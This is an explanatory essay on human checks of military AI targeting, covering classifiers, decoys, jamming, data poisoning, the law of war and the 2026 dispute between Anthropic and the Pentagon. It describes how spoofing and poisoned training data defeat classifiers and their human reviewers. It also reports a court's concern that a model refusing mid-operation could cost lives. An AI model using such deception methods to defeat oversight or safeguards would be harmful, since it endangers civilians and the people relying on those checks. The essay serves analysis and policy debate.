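# Human Verification of Military AI Under Spoofing, Jamming and False Data

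## Identifying a target, and where a person can check the machine

Armed forces use software to find objects on the battlefield, classify them and recommend which to attack. Some weapons also attack without waiting for a person. Human verification is a person's check, before an attack, that the object matches the software's description and that the law of war permits force against it. Enemies put out decoys, jam radio signals and plant false information to defeat both the software and the check. Soldiers, lawyers and engineers disagree about what to do. Some want a person to confirm every target. Others want people to set limits beforehand and supervise the weapons. Still others think this kind of approval is not control, and that states should restrict the weapons themselves.

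### One truck, from first sight to damage report

Take a truck on a road some way behind the front, with a reconnaissance drone overhead. The truck may be carrying shells or flour.

Identifying a target begins with detection. Software draws a box around a warm, moving shape on a cooler road, and a person at the screen can check whether anything is there, since sun-heated rock also glows on an infrared camera. The next step is classification. A program assigns the shape to a category, here "truck", and a person can compare the picture with the label.

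Identification is harder. It means deciding what an object is and whether it is a lawful target, and a correct label may not settle the second question. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), counts warships and military radars as military objectives by their nature. Most other objects are civilian until their purpose or use makes them military, and the signs of that depend heavily on context. So somebody has to ask what a truck is carrying, where it came from and which vehicles it is travelling with. The best check here uses an independent source, one that does not rely on the sensor or data the enemy may have corrupted. If the doubt is about a drone's camera, that source could be an observer near the road.

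NATO allies differ on when positive identification has to happen. In a reservation to NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine, Italy held that it always belongs to the execution phase only in dynamic targeting, which deals with targets as they appear. Crews then identify the object while they focus their sensors on it and fix its position. A target planned in advance could therefore be identified earlier, and the attacking crew would rely on that identification.

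Tracking keeps sensors on the truck, so that the truck attacked is the one someone identified. If it drives under a bridge and two trucks come out, a person should ask which one was identified. American crews who lose a track usually have to fix the target's position again, and sometimes have to start over by finding the target.

In the legal review that follows, staff officers advised by a military lawyer check the target against the rules of engagement (the orders on when force is allowed) and the list of places and objects that nobody may strike. They also estimate the harm to civilians, and a person can check whether that estimate is based on who is near the truck now or who was near it this morning. A commander with the authority to do so then approves or rejects the attack. Most people picture this decision when they hear of human control, but the commander may have only a summary prepared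 by other people and other software.

During the attack, the crew can look again in case a bus has pulled up alongside. Damage assessment comes too late to save this truck, but it can show that the identification was wrong and spare the next one. If analysts record a burnt flour truck as a destroyed ammunition truck, the mistake stays in the files and may later be used to train the software.

Real operations combine these steps. An aircraft that carries both cameras and missiles can find a target and fix its position almost at once, with a much shorter approval process. This removes some of the pauses in which a person might have checked the machine.

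### What a classifier does

The program that categorized the truck is a classifier. Engineers build one by collecting thousands of labeled images and adjusting the program until its answers match the labels. The finished classifier scores a new image for every category on its list. For our truck, the scores might be 0.91 for military truck, 0.07 for civilian truck and 0.02 for tank (invented figures). The screen shows the category with the highest score as the label.

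The scores reflect how well the image fits patterns in the training examples, relative to the other categories on the list, and do not measure what the object is. In many classifiers the scores must add up to one. If combine harvesters are not on the list, the program will label one as some other vehicle, possibly with a high score, unless the engineers built in a way to decline. Jatho and Kroll (2022) write in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in the US Naval Institute's magazine, that such programs repeat known patterns and give guidance even when no known pattern applies.

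A good test result does not remove the problem. In 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, described a hypothetical tank gunner who had to identify 90 per cent of vehicle flash cards correctly to qualify. He could not imagine a well-trained program failing to beat that score, and said the gunner would still decide whether the program was right before firing. Jatho and Kroll object that identifying flash cards is a much smaller task than recognising a target, and that the gunner cannot know from a better average whether the program is right in a particular case.

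Suppose that a classifier correctly identifies 98 per cent of military trucks and 98 per cent of civilian trucks, and that 1,000 trucks pass, of which 20 are military. It will flag nearly all of the 20, but also about 20 of the 980 civilian trucks. Half of the trucks it labels "military" are then civilian, even though it performed exactly as well as in its test. This example assumes that nobody is trying to fool the classifier with an adversarial input, which is an object or image made to push its scores the wrong way.

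### Who identifies, and who fires

Engagement is the decision and act of using force against an identified target. It can follow identification so quickly that the two look like one event, but a person can do either one and leave the other to a machine.

A drone pilot may pick out a truck on video, lock the drone onto it and let the onboard guidance fly the last stretch. The pilot has seen the target but cannot call off the attack once the link is gone. Monocle's *Balancing ethics and efficiency*, a 2026 magazine overview, lists four types of AI now in military use, including guidance that takes a drone to its target after communication fails. In an air-defence battery, the roles can be reversed, with software identifying an aircraft as hostile and a person firing. That person can refuse to fire but may know the aircraft only as a symbol on a screen.

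Three phrases describe the person's place in an engagement.

- *In the loop*: the system cannot attack until a person approves that attack. The American Patriot air-defence missile works this way in its manual mode. As Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, explain, the system can detect and select a target in this mode, but the task of engaging it stays with the operator.
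- *On the loop*: the system attacks unless a supervising person stops it. Warships carry close-in weapons such as the American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that fires at incoming missiles. There is little time to ask permission, so the gun fires by itself while an operator watches. The ICRC notes that the operators of such defences can cancel or suspend an attack.
- *Out of the loop*: after activation, no person can approve or stop an individual attack. An anti-vehicle mine is the old example. The truck sets it off whether it carries shells or flour.

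The phrases describe a way of using a weapon more than the weapon itself. A Patriot crew, for example, can switch to "auto-fire", and the system then engages the selected target independently of the operator. The phrases also don't describe how good the check is, since an operator who has two seconds and a symbol is as much in the loop as one who has an hour of video.

### Software that advises and weapons that attack

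A decision-support system analyses intelligence and recommends targets or actions to people. The Israeli military has used two such systems in Gaza, the Gospel and Lavender, which Monocle describes as sifting intelligence to generate and rank targets. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Both the ICRC and the US Department of Defense, in its Directive 3000.09, include this in their definitions. Neither definition requires artificial intelligence, so a mine qualifies as an autonomous weapon. The weapon's sensors compare the surroundings with a target profile, a general description such as the shape, heat pattern or speed of a type of military vehicle, and a match triggers the strike.

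Blanchard and Bruun, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support software by where each is used in the targeting process. They divide that process into setting goals, finding and listing targets, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. An autonomous weapon acts only during the mission. Decision-support software can be used much earlier, and may have put our truck on a list before any drone took off.

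Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems also differ in how their errors cause harm. If an autonomous weapon's software mistakes a civilian truck for a military one, the weapon attacks it unless something intervenes. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person accepts the output and acts on it. In principle, then, every decision-support system has a human check. Whether the check works depends on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore the output, and on how prone they are to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. In a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC accepted that commanders may use such tools but insisted that people must determine whether an attack is lawful.

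Diplomats have struggled to define "autonomous weapon", partly because of the word "identify". *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that at UN talks in Geneva in September 2025, some delegations seemed to use the word to mean drawing up a target profile, while others meant matching an object on the ground to an existing profile. The ICRC warned that the first, narrower reading could leave out many autonomous weapons, since they cannot write their own profiles. A weapon could do either task without anyone having determined whether the object is a lawful target.

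A year later the same expert group had a working description. In an automatic United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026, which is not an official record, the chair explains that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed to do. He also distinguishes between a particular formation that the attackers have chosen themselves and a class of targets within which the system determines what to strike. In our road example, this is the difference between "this column of trucks" and "any military truck in this valley", and only in the first case has a person identified the actual targets. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair later told a preparatory committee that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

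### Spoofing, jamming and false data

The truck's owners want to save it, or to get the drone's operators to waste a missile on something else. They can try this in three ways, and each affects the human check differently.

An enemy spoofs a system by sending or showing its sensors something false that the system treats as real. Soldiers might build a truck-sized frame of wood and canvas, park it at the edge of a forest and put a heater where the engine would be. On an infrared camera, this looks like a truck with its engine running. The camera and radio link work, and the classifier processes the image as it was trained to, even though the scene is false.

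Jamming drowns a signal in noise without introducing false data. For example, a transmitter near the road broadcasts on the drone's control frequency, and the operator's screen goes blank. The effect depends on which signal the enemy jams. A drone that loses satellite navigation may go astray, but its operator can still see and command it. The operator can do neither if the enemy jams the link between them.

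False data corrupts what the machine has learned or the records that people and machines work from. In data poisoning, someone slips mislabelled pictures into the training collection, so that months later the classifier gives high military scores to civilian trucks with, say, a water tank on the roof. A false entry in a target file can do damage without affecting training. A 1988 accident, in which no enemy had planted false data, shows how such an entry can defeat a person's check. Jatho and Kroll recount that the combat system of the American cruiser USS Vincennes reassigned an Iranian airliner's tracking number to a distant fighter jet. When someone asked about the airliner using its old number, the operator correctly reported that the aircraft now assigned that number was a descending fighter. This helped lead to the decision to shoot down the airliner.

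Deception seems to call for a human check. A person who notices that a truck has left no tyre tracks can stop an attack that would have gone ahead on the classifier's score alone. But jamming can make this check impossible, and an enemy can use a decoy and a jammer together.

When the link fails, the outcome depends on how the designers set the weapon to behave. With a person in the loop, the weapon cannot attack, so the jammer has protected the real truck along with the fake one. With a person on the loop, the weapon either breaks off or carries on with nobody able to stop it. If it carries on, the enemy has in effect removed the person from the loop. That option appeals to militaries. Monocle reports that Ukrainian forces have strong incentives to give their platforms more autonomy, because remotely controlled systems become ineffective once jamming cuts their communications.

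A commander could have a person identify the truck earlier, before the drone flies out of contact. Jamming cannot undo that check, but the identification may be out of date by the time of the strike, because in twenty minutes the truck may unload its shells, take on passengers or change places with another truck. The ICRC therefore wants anyone who activates an autonomous weapon to account in advance for every reasonably foreseeable change between activation and strike, which it considers possible only under strict limits on the targets, the area and the time.

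## The case for a person confirming every target

When a target may change, or the software may have misread it from the start, the simplest rule is that a person must look at that particular target and confirm it before any attack.

Ray Ramos came close to this view after a battle in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, which he describes in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). He was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers who had been fighting for twenty hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and getting closer. His snipers, watching through high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire. The shots went to the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

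Ramos grants that software might have helped that day by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. But he writes that "AI computes; it does not judge." He wants it to inform the person who decides, and he opposes letting it authorise the shot in close ground combat.

Two other defenders of human decisions do not ask for a person to confirm every target. Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the Pentagon should drop the phrase "in the loop" because it covers both an operator who understands the target and one who presses a button whenever a light comes on. He wants people to control targeting software through its design, use and oversight. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, has refused to let the US military use them in fully autonomous weapons, at least for now. Both men give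 reasons that others use to defend requiring a person to confirm every target.

### People and machines err differently

A classifier can label a combine harvester as a military truck. People watching a screen get tired and frightened, and tend to see what they expect, but even a tired person may notice that the vehicle is cutting wheat. *Hands on the Trigger*, a 2026 paper by ARI, an American advocacy group, argues that such errors matter more now than they did with older autonomous weapons, which worked in narrow settings. Armed forces are putting machine learning into a much wider range of operations, and learned systems fail unpredictably when conditions differ from their training data.

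If people and machines fail in different cases, a second check should catch some of what the first one misses. For any target the software nominates:

*chance of a wrong attack = chance that the machine has erred × chance that the person approves, given that error*

Suppose, for illustration, software nominates 100 targets and 20 of them are false. One reviewer has an independent source, such as an observer near the road, and catches 80 per cent of the false targets. Another sees only the feed the enemy has corrupted and catches 20 per cent. Both wrongly reject 5 per cent of the 80 real targets.

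| | False targets attacked | Real targets lost | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 20 | 0 | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Reviewer with an independent source | 4 | 4 | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Reviewer with only the corrupted feed | 16 | 4 | 16 of 92 (about 17%) |

Multiplying the machine's error rate by the person's average error rate can badly underestimate the number of wrong attacks. The reviewer with the corrupted feed makes 20 mistakes in 100 cases, approving 16 false targets and rejecting 4 real ones. Multiplying her 20 per cent error rate by the machine's 20 per cent predicts 4 wrong attacks, but there are 16, because most of her mistakes come in cases where the machine has already failed. An enemy who builds a good decoy is trying to make both the machine and the reviewer fail on the same target.

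The reviewer with an independent source prevents 16 wrong attacks and the other prevents 4, but each also wrongly rejects 4 real targets. Whether the second reviewer is worth having depends on how much harm those rejections do. DiNapoli cites press reports that the Israeli military used to run out of good targets, and that with AI it could assemble new ones faster than it attacked them. Wrongly rejecting a real target matters little when another is waiting, but on a warship under missile attack, one wrong rejection could let a missile sink the ship.

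The tradeoff also changes as the software improves. If only 2 of the 100 nominations were false, the better reviewer would stop fewer than two wrong attacks and reject about five real targets. A commander might still accept that, since a strike on a civilian truck can kill a family, while there may be another chance to hit an ammunition truck. But the argument from different errors can't justify a human check for every weapon at all times, because it depends on the error rates, and automation bias can lower the reviewer's catch rate.

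CNA (2018), an American research organisation, recommended judging weapons in this way. It urged diplomats, who had been discussing forms of human control, to focus on reducing mistaken attacks. Someone who favours confirming every target can accept that test if the reviewer has a real chance of catching the mistake.

### Context and intent

Ramos thinks more data won't close the gap between people and machines on the ground. He imagines a child crouching beside a road, who may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. A figure at an upstairs window may be hanging out washing or getting ready to shoot. A classifier could label the child and the window correctly without determining what either person intends. Soldiers infer intent from behaviour, social cues and what else is happening in the street.

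*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes a similar objection from critics of autonomous weapons. The law protects fighters who are surrendering, unconscious, wounded or sick. The signs of surrender or incapacity can be subtle, and the critics doubt that machines will recognise them. For example, a man who surrenders by walking towards a position with his rifle above his head still matches much of the profile of an armed man.

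People can also hold back when the law would let them attack. DiNapoli imagines an armed drone that follows a group of enemy fighters through a crowded city towards their command post. When they turn into a quieter street, the drone fires, killing them and some civilians. The strike may be lawful, because the civilian deaths were not excessive compared with the military gain. But one block further on, the fighters would have reached a clearing with no civilians, and a person might have waited to fire until then.

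This example is weaker than it first looks, because programmers could tell a drone to wait another block when it predicts there will be fewer civilians ahead. A case from Ukraine is harder to program. In *Keep the Human in the Loop*, the veteran Reed recalls asking his platoon commander in 2022 for permission to drop a grenade on a Russian observation post in a quiet sector. The commander refused, saying that the Russians would take revenge for any deaths and that nobody needed to die. His reason had little to do with what the target was, so a better classifier would not have provided it.

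Reed does not conclude that people can be trusted. He also recalls a former comrade's account, in the *New York Times*, that someone shot bound men after a fight, with no machine involved. Heller (2023), a legal scholar, makes a more general argument from similar doubts. He says critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and controls his emotions. Decades of psychological research show that no such soldier exists, and Heller expects autonomous weapons eventually to comply with the law of war better than people do. Ramos, twenty hours into a firefight with smoke drifting up the ridge, was further from that ideal than from the real soldiers Heller describes.

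*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues that a machine can take over a role that used to rest on human judgement even if it does not decide the way a person would, and that this change in war deserves moral scrutiny. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, opposes autonomous weapons even if they obey the rules better than people do. DiNapoli thinks that people on one side must be involved to recognise the humanity of people on the other.

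The point of these replies is that error rates don't settle the matter, even if Heller's prediction about errors is right. Someone who agrees would accept some extra mistakes to keep a person in the decision, and would have to say how many.

### What the law requires

The main treaty is the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), known as Additional Protocol I and in force since December 1978. Three of its provisions apply when an attacker is unsure of a target.

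- Article 57(2)(a)(i) obliges "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and not a civilian, a civilian object or something under special protection.
- Article 50(1) deals with people. If there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one.
- Article 52(3) deals with objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether the enemy is using one for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

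More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Russia and Ukraine are parties, but the United States and Israel are not. The ICRC regards the duty to verify as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

None of the three provisions mentions software, and none gives a figure for "doubt". The United Kingdom has declared that it applies the presumption in Article 50(1) only when substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. An engineer might translate this into a threshold, for example by making the weapon hold fire below a score of 0.95. But a harvester that the software scored 0.97 as a military truck would pass that threshold without being flagged as doubtful, even though a farmer standing next to it would have strong doubts about the classification.

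The duty to do "everything feasible to verify" a target falls on people, because a machine cannot owe a legal obligation. DiNapoli quotes Kathleen Lawand, who headed the ICRC's arms unit: "It is humans who apply the law and are obliged to respect it." DiNapoli also quotes Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, who argues that the law of war requires fighters to deliberately consider the lives at stake and does not prescribe a calculation. On this reading, a person must look at each target, and a commander who leaves verification to the weapon has not complied with the law.

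The other reading separates who owes the duty from how they carry it out. Commanders already verify targets with radar and with reports from people they have never met. If tests showed that a weapon distinguishes warships from fishing boats better than any lookout can, a commander who chose it and restricted where it could search might have done everything feasible to verify its targets. DiNapoli argues for human control but is dismissive of the claim that AI will be unable to comply with the rules on distinguishing and protecting civilians. He says that if the law already required human control, nobody would need a new ban. That argument is doubtful, because states also write treaties to settle disputes about what existing law means.

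The word "feasible" makes it hard to read an absolute rule into the text. In a 1989 declaration, reproduced in the Dutch government's treaty database, Algeria said that feasible measures are those that are feasible given the circumstances and the information and means available. If an observer near the road can identify the truck in two minutes and the truck isn't going anywhere, a commander who skips the call has probably not done everything feasible. If nobody can reach the observer, the duty requires less of the commander, but that doesn't mean he may attack. The presumptions about doubt still apply, and Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, so a person or a system must be able to notice.

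Some weapons are designed without a data link, so nobody can confirm their targets once they are in flight. Because somebody chose to build and launch them that way, a lawyer could argue that feasibility should be judged before launch, when a person could still have checked the target. That reading would bring the law closer to requiring a person to confirm every target, though it would allow the confirmation to happen before launch.

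### Someone to answer for the decision

After the shooting, Ramos's commander knew who had given the order, and Ramos could explain what he had known. Investigators may find it harder to establish these facts after an attack by an autonomous weapon. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) argues that the law on who is responsible when such a weapon kills the wrong person has not kept up with the weapons that armed forces already field. If a person must confirm each target, investigators can at least identify who approved each attack.

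DiNapoli believes that people can still be held responsible for a strike when no one has confirmed the target. In his example, a commander sends a drone to attack a man in his thirties who is wearing a blue hat, somewhere within a small grid square. The drone kills a civilian. If the square was full of men in blue hats, the blame lies mainly with the commander and the intelligence staff, whose description was too broad. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, the blame may lie with the people who designed and tested it. If the drone could never distinguish blue from yellow and nobody had told the commander, it may lie with those who trained the operators. He admits that investigators may find it hard to establish which of these happened and would need good records.

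*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) also argues that AI speeds up an existing trend without fundamentally changing the moral structure of war. Artillery and strategic bombing had already put distance between those who use force and those who suffer it.

A person at the end of the process can make it harder to find out who was responsible. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. As DiNapoli recounts, the Navy blamed the crew in its report and charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. According to a press account he quotes, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes the blame in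 this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

A reviewer who approves 16 false targets from a corrupted feed could also be blamed for strikes she had little chance of stopping. Her approval would not meet Asaro's own conditions for a legitimate decision to kill, which call for a trained and well-informed person who is accountable for the decision and has enough time to deliberate. A rule that required only a signature would formally satisfy the accountability argument but punish the wrong person.

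### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. The company insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

On 26 February, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. He added that such weapons need proper oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist. But he called the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine vital, and said that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Department of War to make the systems more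 reliable, but the department had not accepted.

Earlier that day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had said on social media that the military did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", the Associated Press reported in *US military would only use Anthropic’s AI technology in legal ways*. The military wanted to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes" and would not let the company dictate limits.

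Parnell's denial rules out less than it may seem to, because a person who switches a weapon on and walks away has been involved. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which need not mean that a person approves each attack. DiNapoli reports that the United States has repeatedly rejected a standard of human control in international discussions. Allied wording is similarly loose. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes British policy as calling for "context-appropriate human involvement". Anthropic did not ask for a person to confirm every target either. The two sides disagreed about whether a supplier could write limits stricter than the law into its contract.

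On 3 March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred its products from defence contracts. Anthropic challenged this in two courts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a federal court in California ruled for the company in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it for speaking publicly. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different statute.

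The appeals court considered a different kind of unreliability, the risk that a model would refuse to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The court found it reasonable for the department to fear that people could die if a model refused during an operation. It did not decide whether the model could safely choose targets. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

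Amodei opposes fully autonomous weapons mostly because the machine might make mistakes. If engineers made mistakes less likely and built the guardrails, most of his objection would no longer apply. DiNapoli would still object, because he thinks a drone could follow every rule and yet kill people whom a human would have spared.

### Where the arguments stop

Ramos makes an exception for what he calls low-clutter environments, such as high altitude, the open ocean and structured airspace, where he accepts that weapons may be able to select and attack targets without direct human authorisation. An incoming mortar shell has no intentions to interpret and is unlikely to be mistaken for a civilian vehicle.

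Human confirmation may add very little when defending against rockets and mortar rounds. The US Army's C-RAM is a gun system that detects and shoots them down. A human operator certifies the target, but a former operator quoted by DiNapoli said that he just pressed the button to authorise the weapon, and that this was close to the limit of what people can react to in so short a time. A more careful check could take so long that the round lands before the gun fires.

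The rule that a person must confirm every target is therefore defensible for only some targets. The case for it is strongest where civilians and fighters mix and someone has time to look. But whether an area of sky or sea is "low-clutter" can change. The Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988 was flying through structured airspace. Before anyone removes the person from the decision, they need to know what else could be in the area at that hour and whether an enemy could make one thing look like another.

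Ramos's mistake also casts doubt on the idea that more human confirmation makes an attack safer. He had intercepts, snipers and a gun team, and all of them indicated an approaching enemy. It is plausible that these checks were not independent, because the intercepts led everyone to expect an enemy and the men who then looked for one believed they saw one. None of the reports he describes established where every friendly soldier was. Asking the other platoons by radio for their exact positions might have done so, because their answers would not have depended on what the snipers thought they saw.

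Software that tracked friendly positions could have raised the same alarm, and Ramos would have welcomed it. The useful second check in his case might well have come from a machine, with the person still making the decision. The check needed information that the first reports did not contain.

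## The case for supervision and limits set in advance

Ramos would let weapons fire without direct human approval in places such as the open ocean, where the case for limits set in advance is strongest. Under this approach, people decide beforehand what a weapon may attack, where, for how long and under what rules. Someone then supervises the weapon and can stop it while the communications link works, but nobody approves each attack. Supporters say this lets people use their judgement when they have time to do so.

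Like DiNapoli, some of them would drop the phrase "in the loop". An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, objects that talk of loops implies continuous human oversight of every attack, which even conventional weapons do not have. A gun crew, for example, cannot call back a shell. It argues that the debate should focus on the person who authorises force before anyone deploys the weapon.

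### Seconds to decide

Consider a warship under attack from a missile that skims the waves. The ship's radar cannot see the missile until it comes over the horizon, at a distance of roughly:

*distance in kilometres = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)*, with both heights in metres

For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 4 metres, this gives about 27 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 90 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres per second covers it in 30.

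The crew gets only part of that time, because the radar has to establish a track and the defences have to aim. The Phalanx gun is a last resort that works only at short range. If it opened fire when a missile was 2 kilometres away, the slower missile would hit the ship in about seven seconds and the faster one in just over two. An operator who needed five seconds to read the display, decide and press a button would use most of the time available against the slower missile, and the faster one would hit before the operator had finished.

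Several missiles at once make this worse. The number of targets one person can check is the warning time divided by the time per check. With 30 seconds of warning and 10 seconds per check, an operator can check three missiles. If eight are coming and a person must confirm every target, the ship is not allowed to shoot at the other five. An enemy who knows the rule can exploit it by sending more missiles than the crew can check.

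The captain sets limits in advance by deciding when to switch the gun to automatic, which directions it covers and how to keep friendly aircraft away. The captain can spend several minutes on these decisions and consult other people. An operator may have only a couple of seconds for each missile, and the former C-RAM operator whom DiNapoli quotes did little in that time except press the button.

Drones are a harder case than they first appear, because they come in large numbers but fly slowly. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in October 2025 Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in its air campaign against Ukrainian cities, an average of about 170 drones a day. But a Shahed usually flies at less than 200 kilometres an hour, so a crew that detects one 30 kilometres away has at least nine minutes,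 long enough to look at it properly and phone an air traffic controller.

If fifty slow drones arrive together, one person has about 11 seconds to confirm each one. The argument for firing on them automatically therefore depends on how many come at once. A crew could reasonably confirm single drones but switch to automatic fire for a swarm.

### Too few people, and links that fail

Numbers are also a problem for the attacker. CSIS describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike mission in which one small drone needs three to six people, including a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. CSIS concludes that software is the only solution, and that people should move back from the front, first to remote-control stations and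 eventually "onto the loop rather than in it".

The staffing figures are a good argument for automating flight and navigation, but a much weaker one for no longer having a person confirm targets, because only one of the people counted makes that decision. An army could automate the pilot's job, let the commander oversee several drones and still require approval for each attack. It would run short of commanders only when the drones found targets faster than the commanders could look at them.

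The risk of losing communications is a better argument for supervision and limits set in advance. Most drones depend on a continuous connection to an operator, and CSIS says that electronic warfare, terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth can all break it. A former Pentagon official, also writing in War on the Rocks, argues that the war in Ukraine showed the need for AI-enabled weapons because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. American planners expect that they may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

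If nobody can reach a weapon after launch, any human judgement has to be made before launch. A strict confirmation rule would restrict such a weapon to targets that someone had already chosen. Supporters of advance limits would also let it search for targets within set bounds, which would allow some drones to attack after losing their link.

### Enemies who accept no restraint

Supporters also cite competition with adversaries. CSIS says Russia is developing its V2U drone without the ethical or regulatory limits that Western countries have, and warns that the United States cannot match Russia's rate of learning "by deliberating". In a primer on American policy, the Congressional Research Service (2026) says some senior defence leaders believe the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

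It is hard to tell how far ahead Russia is. The CSIS paper states that no one has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish and that Russia has come closest. Later it states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements could be true only if "fully autonomous" means something looser than "autonomous from start to finish".

The argument from adversaries also combines two claims. The first is that if an enemy's weapons act within seconds, the defence must be just as fast. This is convincing, but it applies mainly to defence. The second is that restraint is a handicap when the enemy shows none. This is not a legal excuse, because under Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians. It is also incomplete as a military argument. An army that fires at every truck in a valley will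 destroy some ammunition, but it will also waste missiles on trucks carrying flour, and the enemy can increase the waste with canvas decoys.

### Orders written in advance

Supporters still have to explain what a person does instead of approving attacks. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) start from how armies already delegate to people. They think that "meaningful human control", a phrase long used in the debate on autonomous weapons, assumes that machines can do little by themselves and that people must manage every step. They want to replace control with command.

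Australian military doctrine treats command as broader than control. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, makes decisions and leads. Control concerns how others carry out orders. Many Western forces claim to practise *mission command*, a method that goes back to the Prussian army. The commander explains the purpose of an operation, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that outcome.

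One way to apply this to machines is an *advance control directive*, which the Australian researcher Kate Devitt proposed in 2023. It is modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which a patient writes down which treatments she would accept if she became too ill to decide. Similarly, a commander would authorise a machine's future actions while there is time to deliberate. The directive would cover events too fast for a person to follow and operations too slow for anyone to stay alert throughout, such as an underwater drone waiting for weeks.

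Hepworth and colleagues list four functions of mission command: establishing intent, assigning roles, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. For an armed drone sent to stop ammunition trucks in a valley, the work would divide roughly as follows.

- *Before the mission*, the commander writes down the purpose, the kinds of target, the area, the time and the acceptable risk to civilians. Lawyers check the order, and engineers check that the drone can actually carry it out. The commander also names the person who may change or cancel it.
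- *During the mission*, that person watches for changes that would make the order wrong. If refugees start to use the road, she cancels the attack without waiting for the drone to choose a truck. If she may lose contact, the order has to include a time at which the permission expires.
- *After the mission*, investigators compare the drone's log with the order. They can then see whether the drone broke its limits or whether the limits were bad.

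Setting limits in advance would give investigators more to work with than a signature from someone who knew nothing about the target. It also requires the commander to state in writing how much risk to civilians is acceptable, which many commanders might prefer to leave vague.

The comparison with medicine has two weaknesses. A patient decides about her own body, whereas a commander's directive puts other people at risk. A doctor at the bedside can also see when a patient's instructions do not fit an illness she never imagined, but nobody can make that check for a drone without a link. Mission command has a similar weakness when the subordinate is a machine. A lieutenant ordered to stop ammunition trucks will normally understand that the order does not cover one full of fleeing families, but a machine may not. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mission command does not transfer neatly to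 machines, and they answer both yes and no on whether machines can meet several of its principles.

### Handling a machine like a working dog

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes a different model for machines that people cannot fully understand or predict. He would initially treat them somewhat like dogs and call the people who work with them handlers instead of users. A dog handler cannot inspect the dog's reasoning but is still responsible for what it does. Wood thinks the same relationship would make it clear who answers for a machine.

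He also objects to asking simply whether a machine is trustworthy. He cites research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use the word "trust" for two groups of qualities: being capable and reliable (*performance trust*) and being sincere and ethical (*moral trust*). One weapon could hit enemy vehicles every time without taking account of the civilians beside them, while another might strike less reliably because its designers built in safeguards for those civilians. Wood notes that soldiers in a conventional war may trust a highly lethal drone that peacekeepers would not want near them.

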